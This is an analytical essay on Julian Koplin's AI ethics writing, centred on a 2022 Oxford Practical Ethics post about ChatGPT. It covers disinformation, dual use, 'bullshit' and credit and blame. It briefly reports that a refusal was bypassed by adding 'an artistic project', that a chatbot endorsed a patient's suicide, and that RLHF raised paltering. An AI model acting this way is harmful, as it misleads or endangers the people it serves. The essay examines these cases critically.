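# Julian Koplin's AI ethics writing on the Oxford Practical Ethics blog

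## What did Koplin publish on the blog, and how was the post written?

Julian Koplin is a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. He has written about brain organoids (clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory), animals that carry human cells, and, since 2019, computer programs that write text. Practical Ethics is a University of Oxford blog on which philosophers comment on the news. Koplin's only post about AI on the blog is a guest post from December 2022 about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released at the end of November.

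Koplin wrote for the blog as an invited guest. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics ran it at the time and still does, though the centre became the Uehiro Oxford Institute in October 2024. According to the University of Oxford's *Practical Ethics Blog* page, the contributors are researchers and staff from centres in the Philosophy Faculty, with an occasional invited guest, and their arguments are not necessarily the university's.

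The Practical Ethics index, which covers mid-2015 to mid-2026, shows Koplin's name on two other posts, both written with the philosopher Julian Savulescu and neither about AI. The first, from November 2018, is about the ethics of research on brain organoids and came from the news site The Conversation; Koplin was then at the University of Melbourne. The second, from April 2021, is about the moral status of human-monkey chimeras and came from Pursuit, that university's magazine. The index shows no second AI post by Koplin, but it includes only the opening words of each post, so it could miss one that credits him further down.

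Koplin wrote the ChatGPT post, *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models to generate...*, with Joshua Hatherley, who was also at Monash. They write as "we" almost throughout and do not say who contributed what, so the arguments belong to both men, even though it was Koplin who had been writing about AI text for three years and continued to do so.

### Language models before and after ChatGPT

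ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer a user's text. In training, it learns which words tend to follow others. It writes by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text so far, and repeating this until it has a sentence or a page.

Koplin's *The very human language of AI*, published in Pursuit on 8 September 2019, gives examples from an earlier generation of language models. Given the words "I think that cats are", one model finished the sentence with "more than just a cute animal" and went on to call cats a wonderful source of nutrients. Koplin had spent hours experimenting with generated text. He fed an OpenAI model some lines of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* and got back more verse about the same fortune-teller. He also had a model write an article on why Julian Koplin should resign as a philosopher, and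 the result included an imaginary office in Canberra and a poster of Mao Zedong. He built a website, Humans of an Unreal City, that pairs generated text with generated photographs of people who do not exist.

Two ideas in that article are relevant to the later post. The first is that slander of this kind, though harmless in a single copy, might start to be believed if somebody produced enough of it. The second is that people, as Koplin wrote, "readily project human-like minds onto people that don't exist" but struggle to recognise what animal minds have in common with their own. For example, we may fail to see that an octopus is intelligent because its body is so strange to us, while a humanoid robot may look as if it suffers when it feels nothing.

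By 2022, language models' writing had improved a good deal. Earlier models worked best when given an opening to continue, whereas ChatGPT took questions and instructions in ordinary conversation. Koplin and Hatherley identify two advances over GPT-2 and GPT-3. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions about text it had already produced, so a student could start with a reply of 300 to 500 words and keep asking questions until there was enough for a paper. It could also connect separate areas of knowledge. They asked it what luck egalitarianism is (roughly, the view that nobody should be worse off through bad luck) and how a luck egalitarian might respond to heavy spending on research into slowing ageing. Their experience with older models had led them to expect a failure, but they would probably have given the answer a high grade.

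### The essay and the two disclosures

The post opens, under the two men's names, with a six-paragraph essay on ChatGPT and student cheating. After the introduction, the essay gives a paragraph to each of four worries: students who hand in generated text commit plagiarism, they may not understand what the text says, their work will probably be shallow, and they will have little reason to learn to think if they can skip the writing. The conclusion accepts that the tools can help with ideas and rough drafts, but then calls on institutions to make sure that the practice is neither used nor tolerated, which is not quite consistent. The prose is orderly and flat, and the later paragraphs begin with "In addition", "Furthermore" and "Overall".

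The post then has a heading disclosing that an AI generated everything above it. The next five paragraphs are a confession that "we" gave ChatGPT a prompt about plagiarism and it wrote the article. According to the confession, this may surprise many readers because the article seems coherent. It also includes the claims that a text no human wrote is likely to lack depth and that academic work ought to come from human thought and effort.

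The next heading repeats the first, adding "(still)". ChatGPT had written the confession too. Koplin and Hatherley had asked it for both pieces and report that it "managed both tasks with ease." They wait until this point to promise that two humans wrote the rest and that they will flag any further AI text.

The second disclosure is more revealing than the first. Readers fooled by the essay have been careless at most, since nobody expects a trick in the opening paragraphs of an ethics blog. When they reach the confession, they know ChatGPT is involved and are presumably on guard. The confession can still fool them because it is written in the first person, and an admission seems to require someone to make it. Koplin had described this habit of thought in 2019. The confession truthfully said that ChatGPT had written the essay, but misled readers by using the word "we".

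After two reversals, the reader has only the authors' word that the third voice is human, and nothing in the text could prove it.

Koplin and Hatherley make a fairly modest claim. They write that neither text was brilliant or terrible, and that they could not tell either from the work of a competent undergraduate. The demonstration succeeds as an existence proof, since both texts appear in full, are grammatical and on topic, and can be compared with student work by anyone who has marked essays. Koplin and Hatherley later add that the essay had identified all the main issues with using ChatGPT for student work. If so, the essay is a counterexample to its own prediction that generated essays would lack substance.

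But this does not test whether markers can spot AI writing, because the authors knew where the texts came from before they judged them. A blind test would have mixed ChatGPT's essays with real student essays on the same question, hidden the origin of each, and counted how often the markers guessed right. The demonstration also covers only one topic, and an easy one, because general worries about cheating call for no particular reading. The essay cites no sources, although many university assignments would require them. The authors also chose what to print. They give neither the prompts for the two texts nor the number of attempts, although elsewhere in the post they reproduce the openings of ten replies to a single prompt. The post therefore shows that ChatGPT could produce a passable short essay, but not how often it did so, in which subjects, or how many markers it would have fooled.

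### Five concerns, and the case about jobs

With the trick over, Koplin and Hatherley survey the ethical problems of LLMs in general, ChatGPT being only "the latest and most prominent example". They take them in this order:

- malicious use, above all the mass production of disinformation, meaning false or misleading content that somebody spreads in order to deceive
- bad advice, from a system with no understanding of the world it describes
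- bias, including stereotypes that are flattering but monotonous
- jobs
- education, where they return to cheating and suggest what teachers might do about it.

Koplin wrote about related problems in later journal papers. One discusses text generators as a dual-use technology, meaning that they can serve good ends but can also be misused to cause serious harm. In another, he and his co-authors argue that people who use an LLM deserve less credit for good output but can still be fully blamed for bad output. A third is about AI-assisted text that repeats ideas from a source the writer has never come across and so cannot cite.

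In a brief passage on jobs, Koplin and Hatherley write that the perennial fear of machines taking people's work has historically, in the case of AI, been about blue-collar jobs, and that LLMs extend it to white-collar jobs. They do not regard machines taking jobs as bad in itself. Some jobs are dangerous or unpleasant, and it might be nice to give those to machines, provided that society finds some way to look after the people who lose them. They also see an advantage in office workers being exposed as well as manual workers, because this gives an incentive to respond thoughtfully in both sectors and makes it less likely that AI will create what they call a "technologically unemployed underclass".

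For many people, writing is meaningful or enjoyable work, a craft they can hone, with little of the drudgery of an assembly line. A machine that writes fiction and poetry might therefore displace good jobs along with bad ones. The authors mentioned two recent controversies over images. An AI-generated picture had won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair, and The Atlantic had used AI-generated art to illustrate an article unrelated to AI. They expected similar controversies soon over poems, stories and research.

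The distinction is a good one, because income support can replace a lost wage but not the hours a novelist spent on a novel. Still, somebody who loses a writing job can go on writing, and the post doesn't explain what they lose besides the pay. They probably lose time, and perhaps readers and professional standing. A lot of paid writing is also closer to drudgery than to poetry, and the authors say that LLMs can make parts of some jobs less arduous. For Koplin, the tools had even added to the enjoyable kind of work. He describes asking for songs that don't exist, complete with chords, and then finding a way to sing along. The example in the post recommends worshipping ducks.

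The evidence is also thin, which is unsurprising given the date. Both cases come from visual art, and neither shows a job lost. One is a prize, and the other is an illustration that a human artist might otherwise have sold. The weakest step is probably the hopeful one about incentives, since professionals who feel threatened may just as well press for measures that protect professionals as for ones that protect everybody.

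### Three readers reply

The post drew three comments before the blog closed the thread. The first came from Christian Montecillo, who introduced himself as a member of Microsoft's OpenAI team. He wrote that customers who wanted OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service had to pass a thorough vetting of their intended use and have safeguards in place before approval, and that even then an output might be unfit for the public. His comment is more relevant to malicious use and bad advice than to cheating, and the vetting he described applied to business customers, not to students with ChatGPT accounts.

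A second reader praised the authors for discussing how education might adapt as well as what could go wrong. This reader thought the technology had improved greatly over the previous two years and expected as much progress in the next two.

The third called the whole affair "a tempest in a teacup", predicted that the post's thoughts and recommendations would look trite, if not naive, within a year, and said that schools and universities needed to make AI literacy an essential goal of the curriculum.

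That forecast was partly right. Some of the advice to teachers relied on weaknesses that ChatGPT had in 2022, such as its limited knowledge of current events, and was bound to become outdated. Koplin and Hatherley had warned that later models might not share ChatGPT's limitations. The surprise has also worn off. In June 2025 Practical Ethics began a trial series, "Practically Prompted", in which an LLM picks a recent news story and writes a post about it. The label comes at the top, and light human commentary follows the text. Four posts had appeared by the end of August, on subjects from a miscarriage-risk test to facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival.

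The ethical worries have stayed relevant longer than the third reader expected. In February 2026 the same blog published an article by the psychologist Jeremy Gauntlett-Gilbert on mental health chatbots, with "Truth and Bullshit" in its title. Three years earlier, Koplin and Hatherley had already accused ChatGPT of producing bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

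## How could AI text generators be misused, and what should their developers do?

The first concern on Koplin and Hatherley's list is that people will use language models to deceive others in bulk. Their argument has four steps:

1. A language model can write text with far less effort than a person.
2. It can match the tone of writing that readers trust, such as a New York Times report or a scientific article.
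3. People who want to deceive can therefore mass-produce convincing disinformation. They can also flood a website with reviews, all different, that praise their own product or run down a competitor's, or fill social media with posts that make a political view look more popular than it is.
4. With enough of this around, people find it harder to build an accurate picture of the world, which undermines their autonomy, and it distorts politics.

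The reviews and posts in step 3 work differently from fake news because nobody has to believe any particular one. A shopper sees forty reviews, apparently from forty customers, and is swayed by how many there are. A language model helps the deceiver a lot because it can phrase every review differently, and identical reviews are easy to spot.

Fears of AI-written fake news were prominent in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Koplin and Hatherley were puzzled that these fears had since "fallen largely by the wayside", although ChatGPT was much more capable. They also worried that OpenAI's safeguards might not work well and that other developers might not add any. The second worry is more serious, because a propagandist needs only one good model without safeguards.

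### Two experiments from 2019

The evidence for step 2 comes from two studies of models that are now long obsolete.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested GPT-2 on a news story about the seizure of a North Korean ship. They describe the design in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave the publicly available version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. Each of 500 respondents then read the two real paragraphs, followed by either the rest of the Times report or one of the three continuations. The real report seemed credible to 83% of its readers, compared with 72% for the most credible continuation and 58% for the least. About a quarter of those who read the real report said they would share it, which was statistically indistinguishable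 from the figure for the least credible continuation.

Koplin and Hatherley write that readers were "almost as likely" to find the generated articles credible. That's fair for the best continuation but generous for the worst, which trailed by 25 points. Every reader also started with two paragraphs of real Times journalism, which presumably made the rest seem somewhat more credible. Selecting the continuations took human work, which step 1 is supposed to remove. Kreps and McCain defended the selection as realistic because a propagandist would also discard nonsensical output.

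They soon ran a version of the study without picking which stories to use, which appears in OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). This time GPT-2 got only the opening sentence, a program cleaned up the results, and 200 people rated stories from each of three sizes of the model. Average credibility on a ten-point scale was 6.07 for the smallest of the three, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. One respondent complained that a story made no sense because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author wasn't human.

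The second study, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), introduced Grover, a model that writes a whole news article to fit a given headline, date and publication. Paid raters scored 100 articles of each of four kinds, with three raters per article: real news, Grover's version of real news, propaganda from sites such as Infowars and Natural News, and Grover's version of that propaganda. They rated Grover's news below the real news, but they found its propaganda more trustworthy than the original propaganda, with an average score of 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19, a statistically significant difference.

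Beating Infowars on trustworthiness is a low bar. The raters were also answering a question about whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which Zellers and colleagues say emphasises style. So the result supports step 2 as Koplin and Hatherley put it, that models are good at tone, and tells us little about whether anybody came to believe the content. (Koplin describes the study slightly wrongly in his later paper on dual use. He presents a pair of articles on water fluoridation and another on vaccines as separate experiments, when they were sample articles.)

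By the time of the blog post, there was already some evidence on whether generated news changes minds. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) reported three experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. They found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, but that reading them did little to change views on policy. In one experiment, they had GPT-2 write its own versions of immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. Partisans found the story that suited their politics more credible, but neither the real nor the generated stories shifted attitudes to immigration.

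This finding is missing from the post, and it weakens the move from step 3 to step 4. It does not break it, though.

People who spread disinformation may have aims other than changing minds. Kreps and McCain point out in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that Russia's Internet Research Agency was trying to entrench existing attitudes in 2016, and that enough noise may lead citizens to stop listening.

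### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. The second version followed in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

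During those nine months OpenAI watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues report some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no significant attempt to act on it. They caution that state-backed groups are much harder to observe.

The worry probably faded partly because a company had warned of a danger, looked for it and found almost nothing, and experiments then found that the text didn't change minds. Neither result is much evidence about what would happen if a competent government used a better model, so Koplin and Hatherley were right that the fear had faded faster than the evidence justified.

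Withholding the model had a limited effect. Two students at Brown University published a similar one that August, partly to show that it could be done. Zellers and colleagues thought secrecy was the wrong policy. They put the cost of training Grover at about $25,000, which a real adversary could easily afford, and found that Grover was the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternative. They thought keeping generators private deprives defenders of their best tool. However, the 92% accuracy depends on having thousands of examples from the generator, which a defender may not have.

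### Koplin's paper on dual use

Koplin wrote his paper on text generators as a dual-use technology before the blog post, though it was published later, in Ethics and Information Technology in 2023. According to a note in the paper, he wrote it well before ChatGPT. The original draft predates OpenAI's release of the largest GPT-2 model in November 2019, and later revisions added GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model from 2021. The post's passage on malicious use is therefore a short version of an argument Koplin had already worked out.

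Koplin first defines dual-use technologies broadly, as those that "could be used for either good or bad purposes", especially when the bad uses could be disastrous. He then gives a narrower definition from the philosopher Seumas Miller, which requires large-scale harm from malevolence or culpable negligence and so excludes accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Because it includes negligence, Miller's definition also covers the threat that careless publishers could overwhelm readers with cheap, unreliable text without meaning to deceive anyone, which the post discusses separately under bad advice.

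His main life-science case is mousepox, a virus that Australian researchers modified in 2001 to make mice infertile for pest control. The new strain killed every mouse it infected, including vaccinated ones, and the same technique might produce a smallpox virus that vaccines can't stop. Partly because of such cases, the United States set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on risky research.

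Koplin takes from this literature the idea of a pipeline. Somebody has to make a dangerous discovery, a malicious person has to get hold of it, and that person has to use it effectively. Each stage offers a chance to intervene:

| Stage | In the life sciences | For text generators |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Funders weigh the risk of misuse before paying for work on dangerous pathogens | Funders and companies turn down risky projects, ethics committees review others, and researchers get training and codes of conduct |
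| Release | Expert boards advise on publication | Developers stage or restrict access, perhaps on the decision of a panel of officials, computer scientists, security experts and ethicists |
| Use | Vaccination limits the damage from a released virus | Detectors, changes to social media and better information literacy limit the damage from fake news |

In Koplin's view, researchers, companies, journals, funders and governments share responsibility. He acknowledges a weakness in one part of this approach, citing an experiment in which technology professionals who read a professional code of ethics before judging a series of cases answered no differently from a group that hadn't read it. He replies that ethics training presumably works in medicine and so could work in AI, though this is more a hope than an argument.

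Koplin thinks withholding a model is worth considering but achieves little if somebody else is about to publish an equivalent. The physicist Leo Szilard agonised over whether to publish his work on the nuclear chain reaction, and then a team in France published theirs. Similarly, the Brown students released a model like OpenAI's GPT-2, and the developers of GPT-J later released one like GPT-3. Koplin sees the same difficulty with a moratorium. He also suggests that developers might choose not to build more convincing models, though ChatGPT had made that suggestion outdated before the paper was published.

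Koplin spends more time on whether restrictions could be justified at all, given how much computer scientists value openness. If somebody found an easy way to make a pathogen as deadly as smallpox, and terrorists were likely to use it, hardly anyone would insist on publishing the method. But as he says, this example only shows that other concerns can outweigh openness in extreme cases, and text generators are not an extreme case.

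Koplin wants ethicists to help work out how much openness is worth, whether researchers can regulate themselves when their careers depend on publishing, and how cautious to be when the probability of harm is unknown. He asks machine-learning researchers to consider misuse before a project starts as well as at release, and to work with ethicists who have already dealt with these questions in biology. He doesn't recommend a particular policy, so a developer with a finished model and a release date would have a longer list of options but no way to rank them.

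### Kitchen knives and other objections

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, quote Koplin's broad definition of dual use and object that it would cover kitchen knives, which are useful in every home and are involved in at least half of knife crimes. They propose requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use.

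Koplin can answer this objection fairly easily, because their revised definition is close to the narrower one he had already given. He also warns that the term becomes useless if it covers every technology with a remote risk of misuse, and says the degree of harm is what matters. One person with a text generator can reach millions of people without having to go from victim to victim, as a knife attacker must.

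However, the printing press and email also let one person reach millions, and Koplin sets no threshold that would separate them from a text generator. The word "demonstrable" matters because in 2019 researchers had demonstrated that generated text was credible, but the damage to autonomy and democracy was still a forecast.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis favour the analogy with biology, but they raise more serious problems for it. Oversight of dual-use biology relies heavily on public funding, whereas private companies pay for most large language models, so the control over funding in Koplin's first stage would have little effect. They also think the American board's recommendations had no lasting effect on science, partly because biologists couldn't apply instructions to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". That is a discouraging precedent for the similar body Koplin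 suggests for AI.

Their proposals are more concrete than his. They want standard tests for abuse, independent testers who try to make models produce harmful output, and hidden watermarks that identify machine-written text. But their adaptation of the board's seven categories of worrying research to language models is somewhat strained. One category covers work that changes the range of hosts a pathogen can infect, who are its victims, while their version covers the range of people who can carry out an attack.

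Kaffee and colleagues, in *Thorny Roses* (2023), apply the idea of dual use to everyday language research. They surveyed people in the field, wrote a definition of dual use specific to it, and turned the results into a checklist that conferences could add to their existing ethics procedures. They cite Koplin on the need to think about dual use but concentrate on intentional misuse, which leaves out the careless publishers he discusses. A checklist at submission also comes after the research is finished, too late to affect the earliest stage of his pipeline.

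## Can the output be trusted, and who answers for it?

A language model can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. A chatbot asked about a symptom or a scientific finding may state a falsehood as confidently as a fact. Koplin and Hatherley treat this as a separate danger from disinformation and explain it by calling language models bullshitters.

Koplin and Hatherley take the word "bullshit" from Frankfurt, who says that a liar keeps track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Frankfurt also thought that people bullshit whenever they have to talk about something they know nothing about. Koplin and Hatherley argue that ChatGPT is always in this position, because it has learned the connections between words but nothing about the world they describe, and it has to answer anyway. They conclude that it "cannot help bullshitting" and that people shouldn't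 trust its advice.

This argument claims both that the model has no grasp of the world and that its answers are often wrong, but either can be true without the other. A pocket calculator understands nothing and is almost never wrong, while a doctor who understands a disease well can still misdiagnose it. To get from "it doesn't understand" to "don't trust it", the argument needs evidence about how often models go wrong. Koplin and Hatherley offer a handful of examples, mostly from other systems, and all memorable because they are strange.

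### Delphi, the giraffes and the carol

Delphi was a prototype from the Allen Institute for AI that imitated human moral judgements. Koplin and Hatherley say it got many things right, but it also approved of helping a co-worker "when you work at Auschwitz" and disapproved of "failing to abstain from not killing people", which means not killing people.

A hurried person might make that mistake too, so Delphi's verdicts on animals are more revealing. It condemned animal experimentation but praised "furthering scientific knowledge through animal experimentation", so a few approving words reversed its judgement of the same act. We would expect this from a system that had learned which words sound good and which sound bad.

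The blogger Janelle Shane had Galactica, Meta's model for scientific knowledge, complete a sentence about the number of giraffes that have flown on a lunar mission. It gave the number as 28, with 15 on the Moon and 13 on Mars, and in the next sentence changed the split to 17 and 11. Both pairs add up to 28, so the text looks like a careful report even though none of it is true. Shane's sentence made an error more likely by assuming there was a number to give, but "zero" would have completed it correctly, and a scientific tool ought to be able to handle a false assumption.

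The highest-stakes example is a medical chatbot that programmers built on GPT-3 but never intended to release. It responded to a depressed patient in a sympathetic tone and endorsed the patient's decision to commit suicide.

Koplin and Hatherley accept that ChatGPT made fewer obvious mistakes, partly because OpenAI had made it decline some requests, such as those for medical advice. To show that these safeguards could fail, they asked it for a Christmas carol about the symptoms of schizophrenia. It refused, calling the request insensitive. When they asked again and added that the carol was "an artistic project", it wrote one.

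So the refusal depended on how they phrased the request, which is a weakness in a safeguard. However, they were asking for a tasteless carol, not medical advice, and a human songwriter might also reconsider after learning that the carol was for an art project. We can't tell from this example whether four extra words would have got ChatGPT to give a dangerous drug dose.

### Is it the process or the product that makes it bullshit?

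Many people called ChatGPT a bullshitter in the months after its release. Wyatt lists several of them in *Output first*, a set of slides for a philosophy talk, but he says the recent debate started with a later paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to the word "hallucination", the usual name for a model's confident falsehoods. To hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there, but a language model perceives nothing, and it produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. They prefer "bullshit", which they divide into two kinds. Soft bullshit is speech without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound as if he had.

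"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether its function, to sound like a normal conversational partner, counts as an intention to deceive.

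Koplin and Hatherley accuse ChatGPT of soft bullshit, since the passage they quote from Frankfurt is about indifference to truth and not about hidden motives. Hicks and his co-authors are more careful about reliability. They point out that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance, and that a model trained on human writing probably will be, because human writing contains many true sentences. On their view, a correct answer from ChatGPT is still bullshit. This is consistent, but it makes the label much less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

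David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan made roughly this complaint in a reply in 2025. As Wyatt summarises it, they want to judge the output and leave aside the process that led to it. They give three reasons:

- Developers now fine-tune models for correctness, and such models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They still sometimes write things that are false, illogical or shallow.
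- A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't. It is doubtful whether a language model could care about anything, so the comparison treats it too much like a person.
- An account of bullshit ought to pick out some answers and not others. If ChatGPT lists five journal articles that don't exist, that is bullshit. If another chatbot reads a philosopher's draft and finds real flaws in the argument, it isn't.

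Wyatt doesn't think these reasons are decisive, but he builds on them to propose his own definition, on which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't advance any of the inquiry's aims. This seems too broad, because it also covers methodical researchers' honest errors, which may not advance any aims either, and Frankfurt's central point was that bullshit differs from being wrong.

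The choice between the two approaches depends on what we want to use the word "bullshit" for. We can only apply an output test after checking the answer, when we no longer need a warning. We can apply a process test in advance, but it gives the same warning about every answer. That blanket warning was reasonable for the readers Koplin and Hatherley were addressing, who were new to ChatGPT and might mistake its fluency for knowledge. It is less helpful to people who use a model every day and need to know which answers to check. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) goes further and argues that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education because it undermines efforts to reduce harm and hides what the technology could offer. He also thinks that Gunkel and Coghlan don't fully answer Hicks and his co-authors on their own terms.

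There is some evidence that indifference to truth comes in degrees. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure it, and reports that indifference was higher after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that favours the answers people rate highly. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more frequent and more harmful. These results reflect badly on a common training method, but they also count against the idea that a model "cannot help" bullshitting to a fixed extent. Different training can presumably make a model less indifferent to truth.

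### Proofs from a machine that "knows nothing"

Koplin and Hatherley wrote that tools like ChatGPT know "literally nothing about the world we live in." By 2026, this claim had become hard to defend as a guide to what the tools can do. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem, in every dimension. Another of the announced results disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of computer science papers rely on and which concerns how hard certain logic problems are.

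One wrong step can ruin a proof, so nobody can complete a long one just by sounding plausible. A defender of the post could reply that mathematics consists of symbols, and that a system that knows only how symbols connect might do well at it while knowing nothing about giraffes. That reply preserves the claim about understanding. But if manipulating symbols is enough to settle problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, we can infer very little about the quality of a system's answers from its lack of understanding.

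But nobody had to accept these results on trust, because OpenAI had the mathematics and computer science proofs checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. People can't check most chatbot answers with a tool like Lean, including an answer about whether two medicines are safe together.

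False answers have also persisted. Wyatt quotes OpenAI's own summary of a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, in which OpenAI calls hallucinations "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and blames training and evaluation that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This explanation is surprisingly close to Frankfurt's account. A student who loses nothing by guessing and gains nothing by leaving a blank has good reason to answer whether or not he knows. Koplin and Hatherley were right that models produce falsehoods because they have to say something, but probably wrong to attribute this to the nature of language models, since at least part of it comes from how developers train and grade them.

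### Ten stories about a woman

Language models pick up the associations in their training text, such as men with mechanics and women with nurses. Many people worry that AI writing tools will repeat and perhaps strengthen these stereotypes. Koplin and Hatherley think people who raise this worry skip some earlier questions. Is it fair to hold the tools to a higher standard than the media they learned from? Are developers, users or both responsible for objectionable output? What would count as unbiased writing, and is it possible?

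They leave all of these open. On the first, there is a good argument for a higher standard. A novelist with one stock heroine does little harm, because readers can turn to other novelists. If millions of people get their stories from the same model, they see far fewer alternatives to its habits. But somebody has to decide what the higher standard is, and a company that corrects its model's picture of society imposes its own view on all those readers.

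Koplin and Hatherley also suggest that removing insulting stereotypes might leave subtler ones in place or make them worse. They asked ChatGPT for a short story beginning "The woman was a..." and printed the openings of ten replies. Eight call her "a force to be reckoned with", seven of them straight away, and the other two call her "a force of nature". All but one describe her as driven or determined, and several mention her piercing eyes or flowing hair.

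As they say, there is nothing wrong with being a force to be reckoned with. They object that showing a group as only one thing is restricting, and that people who look only for negative portrayals would miss this. The point is good and would hold even without the experiment.

The ten stories show that the phrase was very common in replies to this prompt in this version of ChatGPT. If we treat the stories as independent draws, eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 44% to 97%, and even 44% would be remarkable for one particular phrase.

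The stories about women don't, on their own, show that ChatGPT treated women differently from men. A program that tends to pick likely next words will repeat itself on many subjects, and "The woman was a" can be followed by only certain kinds of phrase. We would need to compare these stories with the ones about men. Koplin and Hatherley describe those as "at least somewhat more diverse", with loners, wanderers, botanists and fishermen among the heroes. That is some evidence that the monotony was worse for women, but they give neither the texts nor a count. A proper test would use many different prompts, change only the word for the person, and define in advance what counts as a repeated trait. Koplin and Hatherley don't claim to have done this, and they say it isn't clear why ChatGPT answered as it did.

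### Credit, blame and the sorcerer's apprentice

In 2023 Koplin and Hatherley joined twelve other researchers, including Porsdam Mann and Earp, in writing *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, a short paper about responsibility for what language models write. It starts from the fact that we blame and praise people on different conditions. We can blame people for a bad result they never intended if they were reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit for a good result, they must have put in some effort, shown some talent or made some sacrifice.

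A language model lets people produce text with very little of any of these. So a user who publishes a chatbot's harmful falsehood without checking it can be fully to blame, while a user who publishes something excellent with equally little work deserves only limited credit.

Porsdam Mann and Savulescu (2023), in *Ethically Speaking*, illustrate this with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. He didn't want to flood the house, but he is still to blame because he set off a process he didn't know how to control. If by luck the broom had finished the chores and stopped, the house would be just as clean as if he had done the work himself, but he would deserve less credit.

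They sum up the asymmetry by saying that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" while the standards for blame stay the same. This isn't quite right, because the bar for credit is still effort, skill or sacrifice. AI just makes it easier to produce something good without meeting it. A user who plans a text, rejects poor drafts and checks every claim has put in effort and skill, and can earn credit in the ordinary way. The checking also protects him from a charge of carelessness. The asymmetry is therefore strongest for people who do hardly anything.

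How much checking is enough also depends on how reliable the model is. The post's warning supports the paper's argument about blame, because it is careless to rely on a model known to produce bullshit. If models become as dependable as calculators for some tasks, users who trust them for those tasks will be harder to blame.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry about an "achievement gap". As people move from writing to supervising machines that write, useful work will still get done, but fewer people will be able to claim it as their achievement. They may remain answerable for whatever goes wrong.

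### Robin's blog post

Some members of the team, though not Koplin or Hatherley, later tested whether the public shares these judgements. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, surveyed between July and September 2023.

Each participant read one story about a character called Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and puts it online. Robin either writes the post by hand, uses a standard language model, or uses a personalised one given extra training on Robin's earlier writing. The post is full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

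The table gives the change in the average rating when Robin uses a model instead of writing by hand. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
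| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Singapore is missing because a programming error showed participants there information about language models even when Robin wasn't using one, and the researchers discarded those participants' answers. The remaining Singaporeans gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

Robin received less credit when using a standard model in all three countries, which fits the theory well. The results for blame also fit it in the United States and China, where using AI made no significant difference. British participants blamed Robin more when Robin used AI, which the theory didn't predict, although this makes the asymmetry between credit and blame larger.

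Earp and colleagues found that Robin got more blame than credit in every condition, including when Robin used no AI, so AI can't be the cause of that gap. They also warn that the credit and blame scales may not be comparable. Their preregistered predictions were about personalised and standard models and did not cover the comparison with writing by hand, which bears most directly on the asymmetry. In November 2023, before publication, Porsdam Mann and Savulescu announced that the work "confirms" the asymmetry, which is too strong. A survey can only show how people assign credit and blame, and they might all be wrong about who deserves it.

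Personalisation had a similar effect on credit for pictures. In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues showed paintings to 774 British participants in two studies. Participants gave an artist more credit for using a personalised image generator than a standard one, but didn't find the picture any more beautiful.

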